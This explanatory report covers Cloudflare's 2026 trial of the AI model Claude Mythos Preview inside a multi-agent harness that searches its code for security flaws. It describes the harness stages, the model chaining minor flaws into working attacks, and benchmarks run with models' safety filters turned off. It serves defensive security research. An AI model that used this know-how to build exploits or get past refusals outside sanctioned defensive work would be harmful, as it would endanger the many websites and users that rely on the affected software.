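# Cloudflare's test of Claude Mythos Preview on its own code

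## What Cloudflare tested and how it got the model

In the spring of 2026 Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for millions of websites and applications, used Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview to search its own code for security flaws. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A limited set of organisations could use it for defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Cloudflare ran the model on more than fifty repositories, each holding the source code of one software project. The main account of the test is Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 18 May.

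### Why flaws in Cloudflare's code matter to others

Most people who use the web use Cloudflare without knowing it. The company runs a reverse proxy, a layer of machines between a website and its visitors. Someone who opens a page on a customer's site connects to a Cloudflare machine, and the request may never reach the customer's own server. According to Cloudflare (2025), a request passes through up to three components. The first handles the encrypted connection. The second, a core proxy, applies the customer's settings and blocks what looks like an attack. The third answers from a stored copy of the page or, if there is none, fetches the page from the customer's server.

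Cloudflare says it sees "roughly a fifth of the web" in *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026). An outside count, W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026), found that 23.9% of all websites used Cloudflare on 16 July 2026. The network has machines in 330 cities and handles an average of over 81 million web requests a second, according to Belson's *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review*. A mistake in Cloudflare's code can therefore hurt people who never chose Cloudflare, and such mistakes have done so at least twice.

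In February 2017 Tavis Ormandy, of Google's security research team Project Zero, noticed corrupted pages from sites behind Cloudflare. A program that rewrote web pages as they passed through was reading past the end of the block of memory that held the page, and sending what it found there to the visitor. Cloudflare (2017) explained that this could include cookies, login tokens and perhaps passwords from an unrelated customer's traffic. Search engines had stored some of the leaked data. The program checked only whether its position was equal to the end of the block, so the check failed to stop it when it had already jumped past the end. The error had been in the code for years but leaked nothing until Cloudflare began to replace the program with a newer one, which slightly changed how the surrounding code handled memory.

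At the worst point, about one request in 3.3 million may have leaked data. Cloudflare switched off the main source of the leak 47 minutes after it received the details, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Ormandy, who nicknamed the flaw "Cloudbleed", thought the company's report was excellent on the engineering but wrote that it "severely downplays the risk to customers" (Fortune, 2017). He thought other web crawlers had probably collected leaked data too, without anyone noticing.

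The second case was an outage that involved no security flaw. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare sends to every machine in its network every few minutes. The software that reads the file had a fixed limit on the number of entries. The new file exceeded the limit, so the software crashed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019.

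### Bugs, vulnerabilities, exploits and proofs

Security engineers have separate words for the ways in which those two mistakes differ. A bug is anything that fails to work as its makers intended, such as a doorbell in a block of flats that does not ring. A burglar gains nothing from that bug. A vulnerability is a bug that a stranger could use to get somewhere they should not be, such as a front door latch that does not quite catch in cold weather. An exploit is the means of using the vulnerability, such as a plastic card pushed in beside the latch. A proof of concept is a small demonstration that a suspected flaw is real, as when a locksmith opens the door once with a card while the landlord watches. In software, the exploit is a piece of code or a specially made input, and the proof of concept is usually a short program or test.

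Inside the building, the caretaker keeps everyone's spare keys in a cupboard with a flimsy lock. On its own, this flaw seems minor because only residents get near the cupboard; an engineer would say the flaw is not reachable from outside. Combined with a way past the front door, it lets an intruder into every flat. Engineers call this combination an exploit chain. Such chains are why a long list of "minor" flaws can be more useful to an attacker than the owner supposes.

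By these definitions, a bug caused the 2025 outage. Cloudbleed was a vulnerability with no known exploit, but before the surrounding code changed, it was a bug that leaked nothing. Large codebases contain many such dormant flaws, and it is hard to tell from reading one whether it will ever matter.

An agent is a language model that works through an assigned task in steps, using tools to open files, run programs and read the results. A harness is the software around the model that gives tasks to many agents, stores their reports and passes results from one stage of the work to the next. Cloudflare built a harness and had Mythos Preview work inside it, so it is difficult to say how much of any result is due to the model alone.

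### Mythos Preview and the decision to withhold it

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model. Anthropic attributed its skill at security work to its general strength in writing code and reasoning about it. In the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. It described three, all patched by then:

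- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it from a distance;
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without noticing anything wrong;
- a chain of several flaws in the core of Linux, through which an ordinary user of a machine could take complete control of it.

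Anthropic had also been cautious with the model inside the company. According to the system card, the technical document that Anthropic publishes with a new model, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Later testing showed that the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic judged that the abilities that made the model valuable to defenders would also speed up attackers if anyone could buy it.

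The second half of that ability worried the company most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an attack and join those blocks into a complete one, and that its skill with exploits was a primary motive for the limited release. A model that only listed suspected flaws would leave most of the work to the attacker. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own trials and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also judged the model a step up from its predecessors.

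Anthropic withheld the model to give defenders a head start, though no rule required it to. It stated in the system card that the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic did not expect the restriction to keep such abilities scarce for long, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, it predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

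Project Glasswing was the means of using that head start. At the launch on 7 April Anthropic named eleven partners besides itself: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Apple; the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit body that supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than forty further organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them. Members could scan their own code and the open-source code they relied on. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits to cover the cost. After that, members would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote, a token being a word or part of a word. Another $4 million went as donations to open-source security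 organisations. Members were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic undertook to report publicly within 90 days. (The scheme has since changed: in October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would move the members into a broader access programme with newer models.)

### How Cloudflare came to have it

Cloudflare is not among the eleven. In its post of 18 May, Cloudflare said only that it had been invited "a few weeks ago". Four days later Anthropic published *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the programme that counted about fifty partners and used Cloudflare's results as an example of what they had achieved after a month. Eleven named organisations and forty-odd unnamed ones make about fifty, so Cloudflare was most likely one of the unnamed group. It may have joined a little after the launch.

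Cloudflare's share of the web makes the choice easy to understand. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it said that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic was describing the new members, but the same reasoning clearly applies to Cloudflare.

Cloudflare's engineers had used Mythos Preview for only weeks when they described it in the May post, but they had been using AI to look for vulnerabilities since 2025. They started by pointing an ordinary coding agent at a repository, and for some months before the post they had been trying a range of models on Cloudflare's own systems. They also ran other leading models through the same harness as Mythos Preview. Their comparison of the models is a matter of professional judgement. Cloudflare chose not to publish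 benchmark scores, reasoning that Mythos Preview was a different kind of tool and did not lend itself to a like-for-like test.

### What the test covered

The fifty-odd repositories held code in live use from five areas. The runtime is the software that executes programs. The edge data path is the code that requests and responses pass through on Cloudflare's machines around the world, and it is where the Cloudbleed flaw sat. The protocol stack implements the shared rules by which computers exchange data. The control plane manages the network and tells its machines how to behave. The trouble in 2025 also began outside the code that handles traffic, during the production of a settings file. The fifth area was open-source software, written and maintained by others, on which Cloudflare's code depends. A flaw there would concern every other organisation that uses it.

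Cloudflare described the setting as a controlled environment, and later as a "ring-fenced research experiment". The agents read source code, compiled pieces of it and tried to make those pieces fail. They did this in test environments that Cloudflare ran, not on the network that serves customers. The test provides limited evidence about real attacks, because the agents had the full source code and an outside attacker would have only the open-source parts.

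The test had also grown by 18 June, when the harness covered 128 repositories in languages including Rust, Go, C, Lua, TypeScript and Python. Cloudflare explained in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), published that day, that it ran the harness with whichever leading model was best for the job at the time, and that a different model checked the findings. The June figures therefore don't measure Mythos Preview alone, because they come from a system that used more than one model, on more than twice as much code as in May.

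### What is public and what is not

Nearly everything known about the test comes from four publications:

- 18 May 2026: Cloudflare described what Mythos Preview did well and badly and set out the stages of the harness. The Decoder, a technology news site, attributed these observations to Grant Bourzikas, the company's chief security officer.
- 22 May 2026: Anthropic gave the first totals for Cloudflare, 2,000 bugs in all, in its update on Project Glasswing.
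- 9 June 2026: Cloudflare described the defences it keeps around its own software, for readers who wanted to know how to limit the harm a flaw can do.
- 18 June 2026: Cloudflare explained how it had built the harness, with detailed counts of findings. It also released the set of written instructions for an AI agent from which the harness had grown, and said it hoped to release the harness itself later.

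None of the three Cloudflare posts identifies an individual flaw that the search found in the company's code, so readers can't learn which component a flaw was in, how serious it was or what the model wrote to prove it. Cloudflare said in May that it had assessed every vulnerability from the work and fixed those that needed fixing.

Outsiders have only totals and general descriptions of the flaws found in 2026. Anthropic gave the usual reason for withholding details across the programme, which is that users need time to update. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. This reason applies well to the open-source projects in the test, but less well to code that only Cloudflare runs, because Cloudflare can install the fix itself and customers don't have to do anything. In 2017, by contrast, Cloudflare published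 the faulty lines of its own program within a week of learning about them, and Ormandy could publicly dispute its account of the danger.

Both companies also have something to sell. Anthropic sells access to its models. Cloudflare acknowledged in its 9 June post that it had built the defences described there almost entirely from its own products, and it has since made the harness a main part of Vulnerability Discovery and Remediation, a service for customers. These interests are no reason to disbelieve the engineers, who were frank about much that went wrong, but no outside party has published a check of the individual findings.

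## How the search for flaws was organised

In 2025, Cloudflare's engineers tried an ordinary coding agent. It produced findings, but they gave it up because it examined very little of the code and was poor at finding anything of value. They instead built a harness that splits the search among hundreds of agents, each with one small job, and keeps the results in a database.

### Why one agent was not enough

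A coding agent designed for building software reads a lot of source code, settles on one hypothesis and keeps adjusting its work until the hypothesis holds up or fails. This suits a developer who wants to add a feature or fix a known bug. Cloudflare described a security researcher as asking many more questions, each much narrower. The researcher might look for a single kind of mistake, such as command injection, in which text from an attacker runs as a command on the machine. After examining one part of the program thoroughly, the researcher moves on to another part or another mistake, and repeats this several thousand times across the codebase. An agent that follows one hypothesis at a time would have to work through those questions one after another.

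A single agent session runs out of memory long before it can search a large repository. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which has to hold everything the agent has read, tried and concluded. When the window is full, the software condenses its contents, and findings from early in the session can be lost. Cloudflare estimated that one session on a repository of 100,000 lines could usefully cover "maybe a tenth of a percent" of the surface before that happened, even with subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts and supervises. Spread evenly over the code, that would be about 100 lines. Cloudflare did not show how it arrived at the number, so it is best read as an experienced guess at the order of magnitude.

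A figure from June complicates the guess. The engineers had written about 450 lines of instructions for an agent to carry out a full security audit of one repository in a single session. Cloudflare reported that one run found about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones. If each session had covered a random tenth of a percent of the code, two sessions would almost never have found the same bug. Perhaps the instructions made a session much more productive than a bare request would, or perhaps the sessions kept returning to the same few places, where the easy bugs were. In the second case, repeating the session finds more bugs, but much of each new run is spent on code that earlier runs already examined.

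Cloudflare still finds a single agent useful when a researcher already has a lead and wants a second opinion on it.

### From instructions to a harness

The engineers ran into three limits while refining those instructions. About an hour into a session, the context window filled up and the agent lost track of bugs it had found earlier. A crash meant starting again, so one dropped connection could waste hours of paid work. An agent with access to only one repository also could not see how other programs used its code, and a surprising number of bugs appear only where two programs interact.

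Cloudflare's engineers solved the memory problem by keeping everything the agents find in a database instead of relying on the model's memory. Each agent receives only what it needs for its own task. Cloudflare keeps each agent's context window less than a quarter full, because a model with a full window starts to make things up. Every stage saves its results as it goes, so a crash loses only the task in progress. The engineers learned to set this up before running many agents at once, so that an unforeseen error would not wipe out a five-hour run.

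In May Cloudflare gave four lessons that pointed towards a harness:

- Narrow tasks give better findings. An agent that has only a general request to find flaws wanders about the repository. It does better with one kind of flaw, one function, a description of how the program fits together and a note of what other agents have already covered.
- A second agent, whose job is to disagree, removes much of the noise. Cloudflare found this far more effective than telling one agent to be careful.
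- Models reason better about whether code is faulty and whether an outsider can reach the fault when each question goes to a separate agent.
- Many agents with small questions cover more code than one agent with an order to be exhaustive, even though the harness then has to weed out duplicates.

Most of this advice is to ask smaller questions, as human researchers do. It reflects the engineers' judgement from running the system. Cloudflare has not published results from removing any of these features and counting the flaws again, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one contributes.

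The engineers built the harness mostly by splitting up their old instructions. They turned each phase of the audit into a separate agent and added the database and a program to hand out tasks. They kept the descriptions of attackers and kinds of bugs nearly unchanged. They also used Mythos Preview to extend their earlier harnesses and adapt them to its strengths. According to Cloudflare, it took about six weeks to go from the first run on a single repository to a system that covered 128. The harness handles every programming language in the company without language-specific adjustments, because the models can already read them all.

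### Mapping the code and hunting through it

The harness that Cloudflare described in May has eight stages: recon, hunt, validate, gapfill, dedupe, trace, feedback and report. To illustrate them, suppose that one repository holds a library of shared code for reading dates, and that three of the company's other programs use it.

Recon, short for reconnaissance, starts with only the repository. An agent reads the code from the top down and passes each subsystem to a helper. Together they draw up the first list of tasks for the hunters and write a document that covers how to build the program, where data enters it and where its trust boundaries lie, meaning the points where data from someone unknown passes into code that relies on it. The document saves each later agent from having to work out the layout of the code, and Cloudflare credits it with reducing the wandering. For the date library,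 recon might note that dates can come from strangers and give the hunters the task of looking for memory errors in the code that reads them.

The recon agent also decides which kinds of attack to look for. Cloudflare said in June that the harness has about ten kinds built in, and that the agent can define others for a particular repository, each with its own method. This helps a company whose code does unusual things, since a fixed list would miss mistakes that are possible in only one program.

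Most of the work happens in the Hunt stage. Each hunter receives one class of attack to look for and a hint about where to look, and reports one or more suspected flaws. In May, about fifty hunters usually worked at once, and each started a handful of helpers to explore the code around its target. Dividing the search this way corrects the basic fault of the single agent, which had to look everywhere itself.

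Hunters can also compile small pieces of the code and run them. Cloudflare wrote that letting them do this in an isolated space improved quality the most. Some faults are hard to see in source code, especially in languages such as C where the programmer manages memory, but become obvious when the program crashes.

When a hunter finds something interesting outside its task, the harness lets it start another hunter with a precise description of what to examine, and then carry on. In a single long session, the agent would either ignore the finding or pursue it and neglect the original question. Hunters started about 9% of all tasks by handing off findings like this. Within the same harness, the share ranged from almost none to about a fifth, depending on the model.

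### Checking, filling gaps and merging duplicates

In the Validate stage, an independent agent takes a single finding, rereads the code, looks for reasons why the hunter is wrong, and confirms or rejects the finding. It works from different instructions and cannot report flaws of its own. The stage exists because a hunter that reviews its own work misses many of its mistakes. In the example, the validator might discover that an earlier line already shortens long dates, in which case the memory error cannot happen.

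Gapfill takes the areas that the hunters flagged as touched but not covered thoroughly and puts them back in the queue as new tasks. Cloudflare introduced it to counteract the model's tendency to drift towards kinds of attack that had already worked. For example, a model that has found two memory errors in the date library may keep looking for memory errors and never examine how the library handles time zones.

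By June the engineers were tracking coverage as a grid, with the areas of a repository along one side and the classes of attack along the other. A filled square means that an agent looked for that kind of flaw in that area, but it may have missed a subtle one. Gapfill creates tasks for squares that still seem poorly covered, and Cloudflare runs it repeatedly until it stops producing findings. When the engineers change an agent's instructions, they test the new version on a repository reserved for this, to see whether coverage improves.

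The dedupe stage merges findings that share a root cause into one record. If four hunters examine the date library from different angles and all find that the same check is missing, the developers should receive one report. Without this stage, the list of findings would grow with the number of agents.

Merging duplicate reports was much harder than the engineers expected. A person can spot the overlaps by eye in a handful of repositories. Across a whole company, comparing the reports' wording or file names was not enough, because two descriptions of a complicated logic error may have little in common even when one fix would resolve both. Cloudflare had to give the job to its own agents, supported by ordinary code that reduces the number of comparisons.

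### Following a flaw into other programs

Trace checks whether an outsider can exploit a confirmed flaw in a shared library. The harness starts one tracing agent for each repository that uses the library. Each agent uses an index of where the company's programs call each other's functions to decide whether attacker-controlled input can reach the flaw from outside the system. Suppose two of the three programs in the example only give the library dates from their own clocks, while the third passes on dates that visitors type into a form. An attacker can then reach the flaw through the third program, but as far as anyone can tell, it is harmless in the other two.

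Cloudflare called this the stage that matters most, because it shows that someone could use a flaw as well as that the flaw exists. It also addresses the last of the three limits, since someone auditing only the date library would never have seen the form. Cloudflare had seen no published account of anyone else tracing flaws this way across a whole company's code, and most of what it had read covered a single repository or a prepared test.

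Cloudflare said in May that its feedback step creates new hunting tasks in the programs that expose flaws found to be reachable. In the example, hunters would then search the program with the form for related mistakes around the point where it passes the date to the library. Without this step, the search would stop at the library, although the danger lies in the program that lets strangers reach the flaw.

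In the Report stage, an agent enters the result into a record with fixed fields, corrects any formatting errors, and submits the record to the system that collects the findings. Fixed fields, unlike free prose, make it possible to sort and count thousands of reports, which allowed Cloudflare to publish totals later.

Several of these jobs had changed by 18 June. Tracing agents now created the new tasks in other repositories. The feedback step collected rejected findings, shallow runs and repeated misses, and used them to rewrite the instructions for tasks still in the queue. A simple script produced the readable report without a model. In general, Cloudflare moved towards using models for work that needs judgement and ordinary code, which is cheaper and more predictable, for the rest.

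According to Cloudflare's June account, the stages overlap, with everything from gapfill onwards running continuously while the hunt is still going on. Some agents add tasks to the queue as others complete them, so a flaw found late can still be checked and traced within the same run. Findings that survive all eight stages go to a separate validation system.

### Size, time and money

By June Cloudflare was running 50 to 200 workers in parallel, and it capped the number of tasks for each repository. Costs varied so much between repositories that the engineers budgeted for each one separately. This let them spend more on code where they were still finding flaws and stop paying for searches that found nothing.

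The hunt stage uses almost all of the computing budget. Each extra pass by gapfill uses roughly half as much computing as the first hunt, so two extra passes about double the computing needed to hunt through a repository. The engineers control coverage mainly by choosing the number of passes. Cloudflare has not said how much money any of this cost, which makes it hard for another company to judge whether it could afford the same search.

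A full run over a typical repository of about 30,000 lines takes three to four hours. The longest run took just over 14 hours. Cloudflare therefore uses the harness for periodic sweeps of existing code and does not run it on every proposed change. It recommends smaller, cheaper systems for checking individual changes.

With this many agents, the engineers had to learn to tell whether a hunter that found nothing had searched clean code or failed unnoticed. Sometimes a fault at the model's provider reached the harness as ordinary text, and the harness recorded the task as complete although no search had happened. A hunt that ended suspiciously fast and led to no further tasks usually meant that something had crashed. The harness now marks any hunter that finishes without findings as shallow and returns its task to the queue. This is a sensible precaution, though it means that the system searches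 clean code at least twice and treats a finding as the normal outcome. Cloudflare deliberately tuned the hunters to report too much and relies on the later stages to discard the wrong reports.

### The tool nobody used and the tools nobody had

The engineers had expected the hunters to use static analysis software, which examines source code for suspicious patterns without running it. They connected Semgrep, a well-known tool of this kind, to every part of the harness that might need it. In a month of runs, the hunters never used it and instead read the code and ran pieces of it.

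Cloudflare took this as a reason not to build static analysis into such a system early on. The evidence about the agents' habits supports that advice, but we don't know whether Semgrep would have caught flaws that the hunters missed, because Cloudflare published no comparison of the two.

The agents' most popular tool let them request other tools. When an agent lacks something it needs to finish a task, it can add an entry to a shared wishlist. It might request a copy of some settings from the live network, or a particular kind of machine on which to test a suspected flaw. While the engineers were writing their June post, an agent added the entry "I need a FreeBSD VM to confirm this PoC end-to-end." This request was for a simulated computer with the FreeBSD operating system, so that the agent could run its proof of concept from start to finish.

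Each entry holds enough detail for the harness to repeat the exact task once a person has supplied the missing item. In some cases another agent can read the logs after the run and make the change. The agents had made 25,472 such requests across the 128 repositories, or about 200 for each. Cloudflare did not report how many it had met or how many were duplicates. Ordinary obstacles, such as the lack of the right machine, often limited the automatic search, and in many cases a person had to provide what was missing.

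### What Cloudflare released

Cloudflare wanted the harness to outlast any one model, so it made the model replaceable. The company regards the organisation around the model as the lasting achievement. In its June post, it pointed out that developers who had built closely around a single model had already seen that model become unavailable or fall behind. Being able to change models also helps because each model the engineers ran on the same code found a different share of the bugs.

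Cloudflare has made only a small part of this setup public. In June, it released a slightly tidied version of the initial instructions as *security-audit-skill*. The instructions guide an agent through an audit of one repository, and their licence lets anyone use and change them.

Cloudflare had hoped to release the harness shortly afterwards, but three months later it had not. On 18 September, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Cloudflare-Skill trennt Finder und Prüfer*, on a German technology site, that the instructions for a single repository were public but the internal system for the whole company was not. No later release is known. By September the published instructions described six phases instead of the original seven, and they called for a record of which parts of the code the agents had covered, much like the grid in the harness.

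Some early users complained about the expense. Cornelißen collected comments from the discussion site Hacker News, where one person had used about 150,000 tokens on a fairly small project and another had used a million on a medium-sized codebase "for nothing". These are anecdotes, and the commenters did not have Cloudflare's harness, its budget or, presumably, Mythos Preview. But they suggest that the instructions alone won't give another company the results Cloudflare reported.

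On 3 September, Cloudflare opened early access to a service for customers built around the harness, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare taps OpenAI’s cyber models to find and block code flaws* (2026). Customers can join only by invitation, and each begins with a single application. The service uses the same sequence of reconnaissance, hunting and validation, and adds information about which parts of a customer's application receive traffic. The engineers had adapted the harness to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in the spring. The new service runs on models from a competitor, OpenAI, including GPT-5.6 Cyber, as Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues explained in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense*.

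## What Mythos Preview did that earlier models did not

Cloudflare designed its harness to run on any model, but its engineers found some models better than others. In May, Cloudflare called Mythos Preview "a real step forward" and singled out its ability to combine several small flaws into one serious attack and to prove a suspected flaw by writing test code, running it and revising it when it failed. On 9 June, Cloudflare pointed out that both tasks, along with finding flaws, used to limit how quickly anyone could produce a working attack.

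### Combining small flaws

Real attacks usually combine several bugs. One flaw might let an attacker read a little of a program's memory and another might let them change a value there, but neither is much use alone. According to Cloudflare, Mythos Preview could work out how to combine several such flaws into a working proof of concept. The engineers thought its reasoning looked like a senior researcher's work and unlike anything an automated scanner produces.

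This matters because security teams usually know of more flaws than they can fix. They rate each flaw's severity, fix the critical ones quickly and leave the low ones in a backlog, sometimes for years. The rating normally describes the flaw by itself. In the block of flats, the caretaker's flimsy cupboard would get a low rating, and would keep it after somebody reported the faulty front door, unless one person happened to read both reports and see the connection.

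Skilled people do make such connections, but a backlog of 300 minor flaws contains 44,850 possible pairs and about 4.5 million possible groups of three. Nearly all are useless, if only because the flaws are in unrelated programs, and an experienced researcher skips most of them by instinct. If a model can do even part of this work cheaply, the low ratings in the backlog become much less reassuring.

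A complete chain also helps defenders decide what to fix first. Removing any one link breaks the chain, so they can prioritize whichever of its flaws is easiest to fix over the hundreds of others, though the remaining links might still fit into a different chain. Cloudflare explained in June that it tuned its hunter agents to over-report partly because subtle flaws could become parts of larger attacks.

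Cloudflare has not said how many chains Mythos Preview completed or how many flaws a typical one used. The model may have completed them routinely or only a few times.

### Proving that a flaw is real

To test a suspected flaw, Mythos Preview wrote code to trigger it, compiled the code in a scratch environment and ran it. If the program behaved as predicted, that proved the flaw. If not, the model read the error, changed its hypothesis and tried again. Cloudflare considered this loop as important as the bugs, because a suspected flaw without a working proof "is speculation".

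Speculative bug reports take developers a lot of time to check. A developer who reads that a function "could in theory" mishandle a long input may need half a day to show that it can't. If the report includes a small program that makes the function fail, the developer can run the program to confirm the bug.

The word "proof" can refer to either triggering a bug or exploiting it, which *ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' hacking ability, treats as "fundamentally different tasks". An agent triggers a bug by making the program reach the faulty code, where it often crashes. Exploiting the bug means turning that failure into something an attacker wants, such as control of the machine, and takes much more knowledge of how the program uses memory. Cloudflare's May post blurs the distinction a little by crediting the model with proving that bugs are exploitable and then describing code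 that triggers them.

The example Cloudflare gave in June is also of a trigger. An agent compiles a loop of about thirty lines and shows that it reads from the wrong place in memory. This proves that the loop is faulty, but not that an attacker could use the fault to do harm.

Proofs of this simpler kind were probably not unique to Mythos Preview. By June Cloudflare had hunted for vulnerabilities with several models. Its harness required a proof of concept for every confirmed finding and gave the models somewhere to run code, so other models were presumably writing such proofs too. The security company XBOW was also less impressed by this side of Mythos Preview than by the rest, finding it "good, but less powerful, at validating exploits", according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Chain construction is therefore more likely to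 be new to Mythos Preview.

### How other models did in the same harness

In a brief comparison, Cloudflare reports that other leading models, run through the same harness, found "a fair number" of the same underlying bugs, and that some reasoned better than its engineers had expected. They fell short at combining their findings. A model would identify a promising bug, explain clearly why it was important, and then stop, leaving the exploit chain unfinished and the engineers unsure whether anyone could exploit the bug.

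Cloudflare did not name these models, say how many "a fair number" was or report how often each model stopped. It gave a reason for not benchmarking them, that Mythos Preview was a different kind of tool, but this is not entirely convincing, because Cloudflare could have given two models the same tasks in the same harness and counted the chains each one finished. Perhaps the engineers never set up the runs to be comparable, since they were trying to find flaws rather than rank models.

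The other models may have stopped short of building chains for reasons other than inability, though inability is the most obvious explanation. A chain needs every link, so a model that found only some of the bugs may have lacked one it needed. The engineers had also used Mythos Preview to adapt the harness to that model's strengths, so the other models were not tested on equal terms.

Safeguards are another possible cause. Mythos Preview came to Cloudflare without the extra safeguards that generally available models have, which are meant to prevent them from writing exploits. Cloudflare did not say whether it had arranged to have these safeguards removed from the other models. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for turning known flaws into working exploits, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed no exploits with its default safety filters switched on. In 88.2%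 of cases, the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. However, blocked requests are usually easy to recognize, and Cloudflare's engineers paid close attention to refusals, so they would probably have noticed if filters had been stopping the other models.

The main results of *ExploitGym* make these alternative explanations less likely. Wang and colleagues switched the safeguards off and gave every model the flaw and an input that triggers it, so no model failed because it hadn't found the flaw. They tested three of Anthropic's models in the same coding agent, Claude Code, and allowed two hours for each of 898 tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, Claude Opus 4.6 on 15 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 7.

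Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that the flaw was not exploitable, similar to what Cloudflare described. With six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first thirty minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to exploit the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it counted two working exploits from Opus 4.6 in several hundred attempts and 181 from Mythos Preview.

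The *ExploitGym* comparison was slightly uneven because Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, but that file is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 tasks using OpenAI's own coding agent, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the ability is unique to Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models, but its lead over its strongest competitor was smaller, and it is unclear whether Cloudflare tried GPT-5.5.

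### How much the harness contributed

Mythos Preview, like earlier models, needed the harness. Cloudflare wrote that its engineers stopped trying to make the model work as an ordinary coding agent, which it called "the wrong job". A month later, Cloudflare wrote that "the harness is the bit that lasts".

Cloudflare's June observation about the harness and the model is about which will still be in use next year, though people have taken it as a statement about which contributes more. A company that expects to replace its model every few months should invest in the harness even if its current model deserves most of the credit. Cloudflare also observed in June that different models find different shares of the bugs in the same code, which suggests that the model matters a good deal.

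*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports the kind of numbers that Cloudflare left out, though not for Mythos Preview. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran 24 combinations of model and agent software through one open-source harness, on the code of a live product whose flaws were not yet public. The runs found 265 confirmed security flaws in total. The best combination found 60.4% of them in two runs, and 14.3% came from one model only.

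They also varied the harness for four of the models. They first gave each model only a request to look for vulnerabilities, and then gave it detailed instructions and a map of how the program's functions call one another. A score weighted toward severe flaws rose by 86% for the smallest model, by 36% and 20% for the two in the middle, and by 2% for GPT-5.5, the strongest. The experiment had only two runs per setting, and the map added to the effect of the instructions only for the smallest model. But if the pattern holds, a better harness helps weak models most and narrows the gap between them and strong models at finding flaws.

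Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports a larger effect. Semgrep, which makes the analysis tool that Cloudflare's agents ignored, tested one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in three harnesses. The model found 6.5 times as large a share of the known flaws in the best harness as in the worst. The test covered a single kind of flaw, and Semgrep sells one of the harnesses. Semgrep could run Mythos only in Anthropic's own harness, and it acknowledged that it therefore could not separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

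In *Mythos*, Sean O'Connor and Thomas Roccia, two security specialists who have not had access to Mythos Preview, draw the strong conclusion that the harness matters more than the model. They cite researchers who found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser by putting a mid-range open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, into a purpose-built harness. AISLE, which sells a competing system, makes a related case in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. It gave small, cheap models the relevant piece of code and found that they could reproduce much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased. AISLE was clear that this did not test searching a whole repository. The right piece of code had already been chosen, and choosing it is a large part of what Cloudflare's harness is for.

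These results mostly concern finding flaws, and Cloudflare and the sceptics do not disagree much about that. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, denied in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Cloudflare had already conceded that other models found many of the same ones. Even Anthropic wrote in May that generally available models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated, and that they were worse at exploiting them. For this reason, the research organisation Epoch AI warned against conflating discovering a flaw with developing an exploit. Much of the argument about Mythos Preview is between people discussing how well it finds flaws and people discussing how well it exploits them.

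It is less clear how much a better harness helps with exploitation. Wang and colleagues ran each model in only one coding agent, without specialised tools for building exploits, and acknowledged that such tools might have raised the scores.

### The same harness with OpenAI's model

Cloudflare's September service for customers superficially resembles the missing experiment because it combines the company's own harness with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber. The harness runs on Cloudflare's systems and sends its prompts to OpenAI's servers. For each flaw, the service proposes a code patch and sometimes a temporary rule for the customer's web application firewall, which blocks requests that look like attacks.

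The change of supplier shows that the harness is portable, as Cloudflare had intended, but not that any competent model would do. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Cyber in August, on the more restricted of two access tiers, as a specialist model for vulnerability research and checking exploits. According to SiliconANGLE, it completed 95% of advanced security requests on one of OpenAI's own benchmarks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5%. The gap probably reflects differences in refusals more than in ability. If the results depended almost entirely on the harness, Cloudflare would have had less reason to seek out a restricted specialist model.

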